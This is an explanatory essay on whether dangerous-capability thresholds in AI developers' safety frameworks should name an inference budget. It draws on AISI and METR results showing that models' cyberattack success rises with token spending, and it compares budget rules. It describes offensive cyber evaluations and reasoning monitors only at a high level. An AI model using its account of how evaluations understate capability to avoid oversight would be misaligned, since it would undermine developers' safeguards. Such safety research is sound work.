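# Should capability thresholds for dangerous AI be tied to a fixed inference budget?

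## What capability thresholds and inference budgets are

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if a model has one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first developer tried it out that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies have different names, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

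Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards or hold the model back. METR found them in nine of the twelve policies, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for the automation of AI research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, explains why developers settled on them. A developer could instead limit risk itself, such as by setting a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI. It could also limit the computing used to train the model, which is easy to count but a poor guide to danger. Capability is more closely tied to harm than the amount of computing is, and it is easier to measure than the probability of harm.

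In law and policy, "compute threshold" nearly always refers to training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing legal regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to the compute used to run a model after training. An inference budget in a capability threshold would count this later compute.

### From a test to a safeguard

OpenAI, for example, sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks, and OpenAI will not deploy it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level brings a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can, without human help, find zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's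 makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal evaluations and expert judgement that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it set up monitors that read the model's written reasoning and alert a security team, which can interrupt risky actions. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model to do so. The company released Astra two days later with the stronger protections described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

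Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Developers therefore have good reason to care whether a model crosses a threshold. A test result does not settle the matter by itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

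The Critical definition is fairly specific about the targets and about human help, but it gives no figure for computing. In September OpenAI added that Astra could do these things "with the right tools and access", but still gave no figure for spending. As written, the definition covers a model that breaks into hardened systems after an hour's work as well as one that needs a month and a million dollars.

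Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, through prompts, tools, further training or more computing. It matters because a careless test will miss abilities that a patient attacker would find, and METR counted seven policies out of twelve that address it. Developers' practices vary considerably. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared their disclosures. Some had tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the safety measures that would make it refuse. One developer used different amounts of repetition for different dangers. It counted a hacking exercise as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded, often allowed a single attempt in its tests of self-improvement, and took the consensus of 32 answers on multiple-choice biology questions. Several other developers reported no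 tests at all.

### How people spend computing on a finished model

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computing a model uses each time it runs after training. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a word fragment, and providers charge by the token. An inference budget is the amount of inference compute that a tester or user allows for one attempt at a task, measured in tokens, dollars or time. This amount hardly mattered for early chatbots. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, Noam Brown (2026) points out that a question to ChatGPT cost less than a penny. Brown is an OpenAI researcher who shared credit for o1, the company's first reasoning model.

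The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps, checks them and abandons approaches that fail before answering. Each step builds on the earlier ones, so the steps run in sequence and longer reasoning means a longer wait. These waits have grown quickly. According to Brown's slides, o1 reasoned for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's gold-medal model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours.

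A model can run for even longer with a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated or parallel attempts. In a cyber test, the scaffold might let the model scan a network, write an exploit, run it, read the error message and try again. Brown estimates that such runs now last days or weeks.

Alternatively, a tester can use the budget in parallel by running many copies of the model on the same task and keeping one result. One method is to take the most common answer. This raised the score of Minerva, an older Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, though Brown notes that the gain flattens out before 100 samples. Another method is to keep the best attempt, which is often more powerful but requires a way to identify it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes this strategy as practical in domains where a candidate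 solution is easy to check. Hacking is often such a domain, since an exploit either opens the system or fails to, but much of biology is not.

The same model can have a much higher chance of completing a dangerous task when it is allowed more attempts. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 10%, ten attempts raise the chance of success to about 65%. Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model that misreads a task tends to misread it the same way every time, so the formula probably overstates the gain from repetition.

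Parallel attempts give an answer sooner but, according to Brown, use compute less efficiently than one long chain of reasoning. Users don't have to build anything to run parallel attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a ChatGPT setting, gpt-5-thinking-pro, that runs the company's reasoning model with parallel compute.

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made inference compute a main way to improve performance. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the announcement included a chart showing that scores on a hard mathematics test rose with the compute spent on the task. *Scaling inference* notes that each tenfold increase in compute raised scores by about the same amount. DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind followed shortly after, according to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*.

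### At what budget?

A threshold that mentions only what "the model" can do implies that capability is fixed, regardless of the inference budget. That used to be roughly true. In an interview on No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown recalled that GPT-3 with $10 million could do hardly more than GPT-3 with $10. A current model with $10,000 can do far more than the same model with $10. Developers wrote many of their frameworks around the time of ChatGPT, before scaling test-time compute mattered much, and the frameworks still mostly leave out the budget, though Brown said some do better than others.

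Brown made the argument at length in a June 2026 essay, "Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute", and gave a talk under the same title at ICML, a machine-learning conference. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, a newsletter post, quotes the central passage. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer may delay its release until mitigations are in place. But if capability depends on inference compute, Brown asks, "at what inference budget should safety evaluations be run?" Every test has to stop somewhere, so if the developer's framework doesn't specify a budget, whoever sets up the test chooses one.

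In his Stanford slides, he puts the typical safety evaluation at under $100 and says a dedicated state actor could easily spend $10 million on inference, which is at least 100,000 times as much. The figures are round and he gives no source for them on the slides, so they are best read as one insider's estimate. A state is also only one kind of threat actor (a person, group or state that a developer assumes is trying to cause harm with the model), and a lone criminal has less to spend.

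In the abstract of *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown recommends that evaluators plot performance against compute instead of reporting a single number, and that benchmarks and preparedness frameworks account for realistic high-compute use. For safety tests, the slides add projection: testers run the model up to a budget that is practical for them, look at how steeply its success is still rising, and use the slope to estimate how much a larger budget would improve it. In the interview, Brown acknowledged that there has been little research on how to do this. He also declined to say whether developers should release such models in the meantime.

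Readers may reasonably question this argument because it comes from an OpenAI employee. His employer sells inference, and he helped build the models that made it valuable. But the argument also implies that safety tests at OpenAI and its rivals may use too little inference compute, which is awkward for an insider to say. He also has outside support. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported that modest compute limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators report capability over a range of budgets.

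Brown says he often hears that testers should raise the inference budget until the score stops rising, then judge the model at that plateau. If the plateau always came early, no framework would need to name a budget. Brown answers that a well-scaffolded model can now keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks, longer than anyone can reasonably test. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reports that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it covers. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a plateau can exist beyond what a tester can pay for. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* finds that a single budget comes close to the high-budget result on some benchmarks but misses substantial gains on others. Before relying on the plateau, a tester would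 have to know which sort of task a given threat is, and finding out requires the high-budget runs the tester hoped to avoid.

Later proposals have not solved the problem. Late in 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared capability thresholds across the industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they would measure progress by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and calculating it requires no long runs. But it misses the improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, a limitation that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model's perplexity would be the same whether it had $10 or $10 million to spend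 on inference.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 50% success rate on some dangerous task, and one model completes the task at the rates below. All the numbers are made up.

| Inference budget per run | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| $10 | 0.1% |
| $100 | 2% |
| $1,000 | 10% |
| $10,000 | 35% |
| $100,000 | 60% |

These points form a capability curve, which plots a model's success rate against the inference budget. A developer who tests the model at $100 a run finds a 2% success rate and concludes that it is well short of the threshold. A developer who tests it at $100,000 a run finds a 60% success rate and has to strengthen safeguards. Both have tested correctly, because the threshold doesn't specify an inference budget.

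A developer could supply the missing number as either a fixed budget or a budget cap. A fixed budget means judging the model at one stated amount of spending, while a budget cap means judging it by its best performance at any amount up to a stated ceiling.

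## How much measured capability depends on the budget

The broadest evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which Jessica McFadyen and four colleagues at AISI published in June 2026. They gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow and recorded when each success occurred. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the overall pattern of the results matters more here than the scores, which are out of date.

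### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

The six models attempted five benchmarks. TerminalBench contains tasks done by typing commands into a computer, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks require changes to real software. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many fields. HealthBench contains medical conversations, and a second model grades the responses against rubrics that physicians wrote.

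McFadyen and colleagues added results that AISI had already collected on two cyber tests. Ten models had attempted a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Five models had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

Each model ran five times on every task under each set of conditions. A run could use up to 5, 10 or 30 million tokens on the five main benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part of a run on the main benchmarks with the model's own summary once the run passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers. After each submission, it was told whether the answer was right in half of the runs, and only that the answer had been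 saved in the other half. The scaffold ended a run if the model kept submitting the same answer.

To draw a capability curve, the researchers noted the best score *s* that each run reached and the token count *κ* at which the run first reached it. A run counts as zero before *κ* and as *s* from then on. The height of the curve at a budget of *t* tokens is the average over all *N* runs:

S(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *sᵢ* · 1(*κᵢ* ≤ *t*)

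The term 1(*κᵢ* ≤ *t*) equals 1 if run *i* had reached its best score by *t* tokens, and 0 otherwise. A curve built this way can flatten but never fall, because a run still counts as a success if the model finds the right answer and then abandons it for a wrong one. That's a fair way to judge the danger from someone who can recognise a working result, but it overstates the danger from someone who can't. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a correct answer and then moved away from it.

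The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from what testers usually allow to the cap in this experiment. For benchmarks that limit time or turns instead of tokens, the researchers estimated a token equivalent from their own runs. The last column is calculated from the other three and shows the points gained for each tenfold increase in tokens, which puts the benchmarks on one scale.

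| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Cap in the experiment | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

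TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points is large for a budget increase of only 37%, from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. The rate of 9 points is rough because it comes from such a narrow range, but all six models were still improving at the cap. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary for a wider audience, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. That figure is compatible with the small gains in the table because they cover different parts of the curve.

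The FrontierMath result deserves less weight than its size suggests. It comes from only twelve problems, and the researchers report a margin of error of plus or minus 11 points on the gain.

Averages like these probably understate how sharply success can change on a single task. A benchmark includes problems that a model solves almost immediately and problems it never solves, and a larger budget doesn't change the result on either kind. The invented curve in the previous section rises 25 points with each tenfold increase in budget from $1,000 to $100,000, about twice the steepest rate in the table. A rise that steep would be extreme for a whole benchmark but not for one dangerous task.

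McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each curve had flattened by the time the tokens ran out. They took the gain over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

A curve counted as flat if *g* was below 1 point, meaning the last doubling of the budget had added less than about 0.3 points. By this standard, every model levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off somewhere between the usual budget and the cap. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

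A model's performance on The Last Ones can level off for different reasons as the token budget grows. Three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack and had little left to gain.

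Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On the capture-the-flag tasks, their scores rose more steeply as the budget grew, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release order and steepness. Newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, and these improvements were larger and more widespread than any saving in tokens. A budget that was ample for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's on the same test.

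Most published scores don't come with enough information for a reader to adjust for the effect of the budget. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published accounts of tests on these benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit.

### Cyberattacks

AISI had noticed the effect in hacking a few months earlier. Working with Irregular, a company that tests the offensive security skills of AI models, it gave models released up to and including November 2025 much larger budgets on private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens a run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, explains that extra budget had rarely helped earlier models because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. The recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved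 only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. To show what this could mean for a threshold, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 percentage points. If the pattern held, going from 30% to 55% would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

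The early gains are very cheap, though further gains eventually become expensive. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100. Almost any attacker could afford these amounts.

AISI acknowledged that it had enough runs to show that success rises with the budget but too few to estimate the rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. The capture-the-flag curves in the June paper also come from AISI's earlier testing, so they aren't independent confirmation.

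The Last Ones is a longer test, with 32 steps that run from surveying the network to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In a March 2026 paper, Linus Folkerts and colleagues from AISI and Irregular tested models on it with budgets from 10 million to 100 million tokens. AISI found that no model could finish on less than 30 million tokens.

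AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and its average was still rising at 100 million tokens. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 runs. The curve that levelled off in the June paper was for this later version. The simulated network had no defenders, so the success rates are a poor guide to attacks on a well-run company. The lack of defenders matters less when comparing budgets, because the network was the same at every budget.

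AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

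GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped GPT-6.2 Astra at 50 million tokens, at least half of its runs would have failed. At 2.5 million tokens, the limit AISI uses for its long-running trend charts, it would probably have failed every time. Depending on the token limit, the same model could have scored close to 0% or close to 100% on the same task, for a difference of less than $200 a run.

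The absolute result calls for caution because the tests ran without the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. None of these conditions would remove the advantage of a long run over a short one.

Some recent test reports don't state an inference budget. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges against real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, and neither solved any in the hardest category, Elite. Irregular describes the tasks in some detail but states no limit on tokens or turns, so readers can't tell whether Astra lacked the ability to solve the Elite challenges or could have solved some with a larger budget.

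### Why the longest tasks fail first

A small budget lowers scores mostly on long tasks, which greatly affects a popular measure of progress called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI tests a model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve of success against length, and finds the length at which predicted success is 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

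Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate of the frontier time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For one recent model, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Because newer models gain more from the extra tokens, the trend among models released over the preceding year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. A developer who used the slower trend to estimate when its next model would cross a threshold would get too late a date.

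Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI looked at 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and for each one it found the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens. That number grew as a power law, in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs between about 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. Under any fixed budget, tasks beyond a certain length need more tokens than the budget allows, even in the most efficient run. Models fail these tasks because they run out of tokens, but the failures look the same as a lack of ability.

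In The Last Ones, 30 million tokens for 20 hours of human work comes to 1.5 million tokens per hour of work. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cover about an hour and 40 minutes.

That conversion rate is far from constant, however. In May AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved all six of its cyber tasks estimated to take humans over eight hours, on every attempt, within 2.5 million tokens. That is at most about 300,000 tokens per human hour, a fifth of the rate on The Last Ones. The model may have become more efficient, or the estimates of human time may be too long, since AISI has few timed human attempts at those six tasks. The rate isn't constant in AISI's rounded examples either, where a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions, so token use grows more than proportionally with human time.

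Token use is also falling on some kinds of work. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks. A fixed budget still cuts off a model's longest tasks first, but the task length at which it does so can change a lot in one model generation.

The 14-hour estimate is less reliable than the 4-hour one. In May the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. AISI wrote then that horizons became "impossible to calculate" without the 2.5-million-token limit, because the best models succeeded at nearly every task. Unless AISI has added longer tasks since, the 14-hour figure is extrapolated beyond its longest task. Even without that estimate, the horizon rises sixfold, from 40 minutes to 4 hours, which is within the range of the tasks.

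Some support comes from outside AISI. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a web summary of another cyber study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours after its failed tasks were rerun with 10 million tokens. Some of that gain may be luck, because only the failed tasks got a second attempt.

### Where more computing bought little

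HealthBench is the clearest counterexample. Raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added a third of a point. Every HealthBench run without feedback ended because the model was repeating itself, not because it ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, over 90% of unsolved runs also ended in repetition with tokens left.

Still, HealthBench scores stay flat only when the budget goes into one long run. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten shorter runs and counted a success if any of the ten succeeded, the average success rate on HealthBench rose from 50% to 78%. For this comparison, they counted an answer as a success if it scored above the overall median. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and barely moved on FrontierMath. Someone still has to pick out the good answer, which a doctor could probably do but a layperson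 might not be able to.

This fits AISI's explanation that models gain most from extra computing when they can check their own work. A model can run code or try an exploit, but it can't check medical advice by writing more of it. The feedback experiment partly supports this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback made no significant difference to eventual success, probably because models could run code on both benchmarks and so could already test their ideas.

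McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier work by Gema and colleagues and by Laban and colleagues in which performance fell as runs got longer. Their own main curves could not have shown such a fall, because a success still counts at every larger budget once a run has achieved it. A model in a safety test therefore isn't always most dangerous at the largest budget. A budget cap allows for that, but a fixed budget set very high might not.

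The evidence on software engineering is mixed, which matters for thresholds on the automation of AI research. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro barely rose when the budget nearly doubled, and AISI acknowledges METR results suggesting that some software tasks stop benefiting at high token counts. But on MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model kept making progress with up to 1 billion tokens. AISI notes that the work would have taken a human engineer weeks. The length of the task may matter more than the field, because a model that can fix a bug within a few million tokens has no use for a billion.

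### Cyber and biological thresholds

The evidence for cyber thresholds is strong enough to act on. Success was still rising at 50 million tokens for every model in the capture-the-flag suite, and Zero Energy took more than that in a typical run. A low score on a cyber test with a small token budget is therefore a lower bound, and the true figure could be much higher. A developer that wants to rule out a cyber capability has to run the test with a large budget or show that the model's success rate has stopped rising with more tokens.

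Biology is harder to judge. AISI tests models with question sets and by having them write laboratory protocols and troubleshoot experiments. A model can't find out whether its protocol works by reasoning for longer, because somebody has to carry out the experiment, and inference budgets don't include laboratory time. This is a reason to expect performance to plateau at a smaller budget than in hacking, and the HealthBench result is consistent with that.

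HealthBench is limited evidence, though, because it measures the quality of medical advice rather than help with a weapon. Humanity's Last Exam resembles a biology question set at least as closely, since it also asks for expert knowledge and gives the model no tools. The larger budget added 8.3 points there without any feedback. Some biology work is also done on a computer. If software can score a model's candidate designs, the model can try many of them and keep the best, and success might then rise with the budget as it does in hacking. That is conjecture, since none of McFadyen and colleagues' seven benchmarks covers work on pathogens, and AISI has tested the link between human time and tokens only in cyber and software tasks.

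A developer with a biological threshold therefore can't assume that scores will plateau early or that they will keep rising. On HealthBench, a 16,000-token run came within a point of the best score from a long run, so a few runs at ten and a hundred times the usual budget would reveal a similar plateau in the developer's own test. If scores were still rising at those budgets, the developer would need to treat its biology results as lower bounds too.

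## Ways to write a budget into a threshold

A developer needs a rule that turns a capability curve into a decision, whether success levels off early or keeps rising. Here *s*(*x*) is the model's success when it spends *x* dollars on a task, and *t* is the level of success that counts as dangerous. Success can be the chance of completing one task or the share of a set of tasks the model completes. Dollars are the easiest unit to compare with the cost of doing the work some other way. METR uses much the same notation in a 2026 note that catalogues measures of an agent's ability. The note is about measurement rather than safety policy, and in it METR mostly avoids recommending one measure over another.

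The invented model from earlier succeeds 35% of the time at $10,000 a run and 60% at $100,000, and its developer's threshold is 50%. Write *C*(*t*) for the least spending at which a model reaches *t*. The invented figures don't include a 50% success rate, but a straight line between those two points, with spending on a log scale, gives an estimate. A rate of 50% is 15 points above 35%, out of a rise of 25 points, so it lies 0.6 of the way from $10,000 (10⁴) to $100,000 (10⁵):

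*C*(50%) ≈ 10^(4 + 0.6) ≈ $40,000

Suppose also that hiring people to do the task would cost $50,000, another invented figure. Whether the model crosses the threshold then depends on which of six possible rules applies.

| Rule | The model has crossed if | In symbols | Verdict on the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated budget | it "can" do the task | *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, with *x* left open | Depends on the tester |
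| Fixed budget of $1,000 | it reaches *t* when it spends exactly *b* | *s*(*b*) ≥ *t* | Not crossed (10%) |
| Budget cap of $100,000 | its best score at any spending up to *B* reaches *t* | max *s*(*x*) over *x* ≤ *B* is at least *t* | Crossed (60%) |
| Plateau score | it reaches *t* where its curve flattens, at *x*ₚ | *s*(*x*ₚ) ≥ *t* | Crossed, if success never falls |
| Parity with human cost | reaching *t* costs no more than hiring people, *H*(*t*) | *C*(*t*) ≤ *H*(*t*) | Crossed ($40,000 against $50,000) |
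| Several budgets: $1,000, $50,000 and $1 million | each ceiling *Bᵢ* has its own safeguards | smallest *Bᵢ* with *C*(*t*) ≤ *Bᵢ* | Safeguards for the $50,000 ceiling |

### Stating the cap as a price

A developer can also write a cap in terms of *C*(*t*), the smallest inference budget that brings success to at least *t*. The model has crossed the threshold if *C*(*t*) ≤ *B*. This rule always gives the same result as the cap. If *C*(*t*) ≤ *B*, some budget no larger than *B* brings success to at least *t*, so the best score within *B* is at least *t*. Conversely, if the best score within *B* is at least *t*, the budget that produced it is no larger than *B*, so *C*(*t*) ≤ *B*. Neither step assumes that success rises steadily with the budget.

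People who compare optimisation algorithms face the same choice between fixing the budget and fixing the target. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), a guide to scoring on a benchmarking platform, describes these as vertical and horizontal cuts through a graph of performance against effort. Hansen and colleagues prefer to fix the target because the resulting ratios have a plain meaning. If one model reaches a 50% success rate for a tenth of another's price, we know how much less money it needs for the same result, whereas a doubled success rate at $1,000 doesn't show how much harder the improvement was to get.

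A developer can also use the price to see how close a model is to the threshold. At a cost of $40,000, the invented model doesn't cross a threshold with a $30,000 cap, but a modest improvement would take the next version across it.

However, a run that never reaches the target doesn't give a price for reaching it. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Benchmarking in Optimization* that anyone who measures the budget needed to reach a target needs a rule for such runs. Tests of dangerous abilities will often end this way. If a tester tries budgets up to $10,000 and the best success rate is 35%, the tester can conclude only that *C*(50%) is more than $10,000. That is enough to decide whether the model crosses a threshold with a $10,000 cap, but not one with a $100,000 cap.

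### Where the amount comes from

Taken literally, a threshold with no stated budget counts a model as having crossed if it could reach *t* on any budget, however large. Nobody applies this reading in practice, and it covers far more than the drafters probably meant. Hansen and colleagues note that an algorithm with some randomness in its starting point, restarted often enough, reaches any attainable target with probability one, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. The same applies to a model with any chance of completing the task, as long as each attempt starts afresh and somebody can recognise success.

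A plateau rule sets the budget at the point where the performance curve flattens, and the developer decides how small a gain counts as flat. METR has used this approach. According to its note, which quotes the original paper on time horizons, models received enough tokens to reach a plateau. The note adds that the measure has no value if the curve never flattens.

The rule can also fail by mistaking a slow start for a plateau, as the invented model shows. By McFadyen and colleagues' standard of less than 1 point per tenfold increase, its curve never flattens in the range tested. The tester can still stop at $100,000, because success has already passed 50% and any plateau would be above that unless success falls later. But with a tolerance of 2 points, the tester would stop almost immediately and clear the model at a success rate of 0.1%, because the step from $10 to $100 adds only 1.9 points.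 Success on a hard task can stay near zero until the budget is large enough for the model to make progress, so a plateau near zero is much weaker evidence of inability than a plateau at 30%.

A threshold can cap a model's budget at what it would cost to have humans do the same task. METR expresses the comparison as a ratio, the human cost of reaching a score divided by the agent's cost, and a model crosses the threshold when the ratio reaches 1. The advantage is that the cap adjusts to the task, whereas a fixed ceiling of $50,000 is generous for a job that an expert finishes in an afternoon and far too low for one that takes a team a year.

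It is difficult to find out what people would charge. In a separate study, METR (2026) tried to compare human and agent costs on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then ran agents on the same problem and estimated what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget up to which an agent gets more improvement for the money than people would, and beyond which people do better. The estimates ranged from $0 to about $3,000. Under a parity rule, the same model could therefore cross a modest *t* but not an ambitious one.

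METR calls its human cost estimates highly uncertain, even for work that people do openly and will talk about, whereas nobody can interview contributors to a biological weapon. For some tasks, *H*(*t*) may not exist because no team could succeed at any price. A parity rule needs a fallback for these tasks, and the natural one is to count any model that reaches *t* as having crossed the threshold, since it would add an ability that money can't currently buy.

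The NanoGPT runs also show why *x* should include more than inference. Running experiments accounted for around 70% to 90% of the cost in most of them, though METR thinks its setup was inefficient. A budget that counted only inference would have left out most of the cost, and parity requires counting the full cost on both sides.

A developer can set several cost ceilings and attach safeguards to each, with the strictest reserved for abilities that are cheap to use. If a later version of the invented model reached 50% for $900 instead of $40,000, it would fall under the $1,000 ceiling, and the developer would tighten the safeguards without redefining the dangerous ability. Separate ceilings can also represent threat actors with different resources. McFadyen and colleagues make a related point about testing, that the expensive end of a curve is informative about well-resourced actors and the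 cheap end about everyone else. However, the developer has to defend three or four ceilings instead of one, and the approach only makes sense if the safeguards can vary in strictness.

### When a fixed budget and a cap disagree

The $1,000 fixed budget and the $100,000 cap give different verdicts on the invented model because the amounts differ. The form of the rule has nothing to do with it. If success never falls as spending rises, the best score within a ceiling is always the score at the ceiling:

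max *s*(*x*) over *x* ≤ *B* = *s*(*B*)

A fixed budget of $100,000 leads to the same verdict as a cap of $100,000 unless the model does worse at $100,000 than at some smaller amount.

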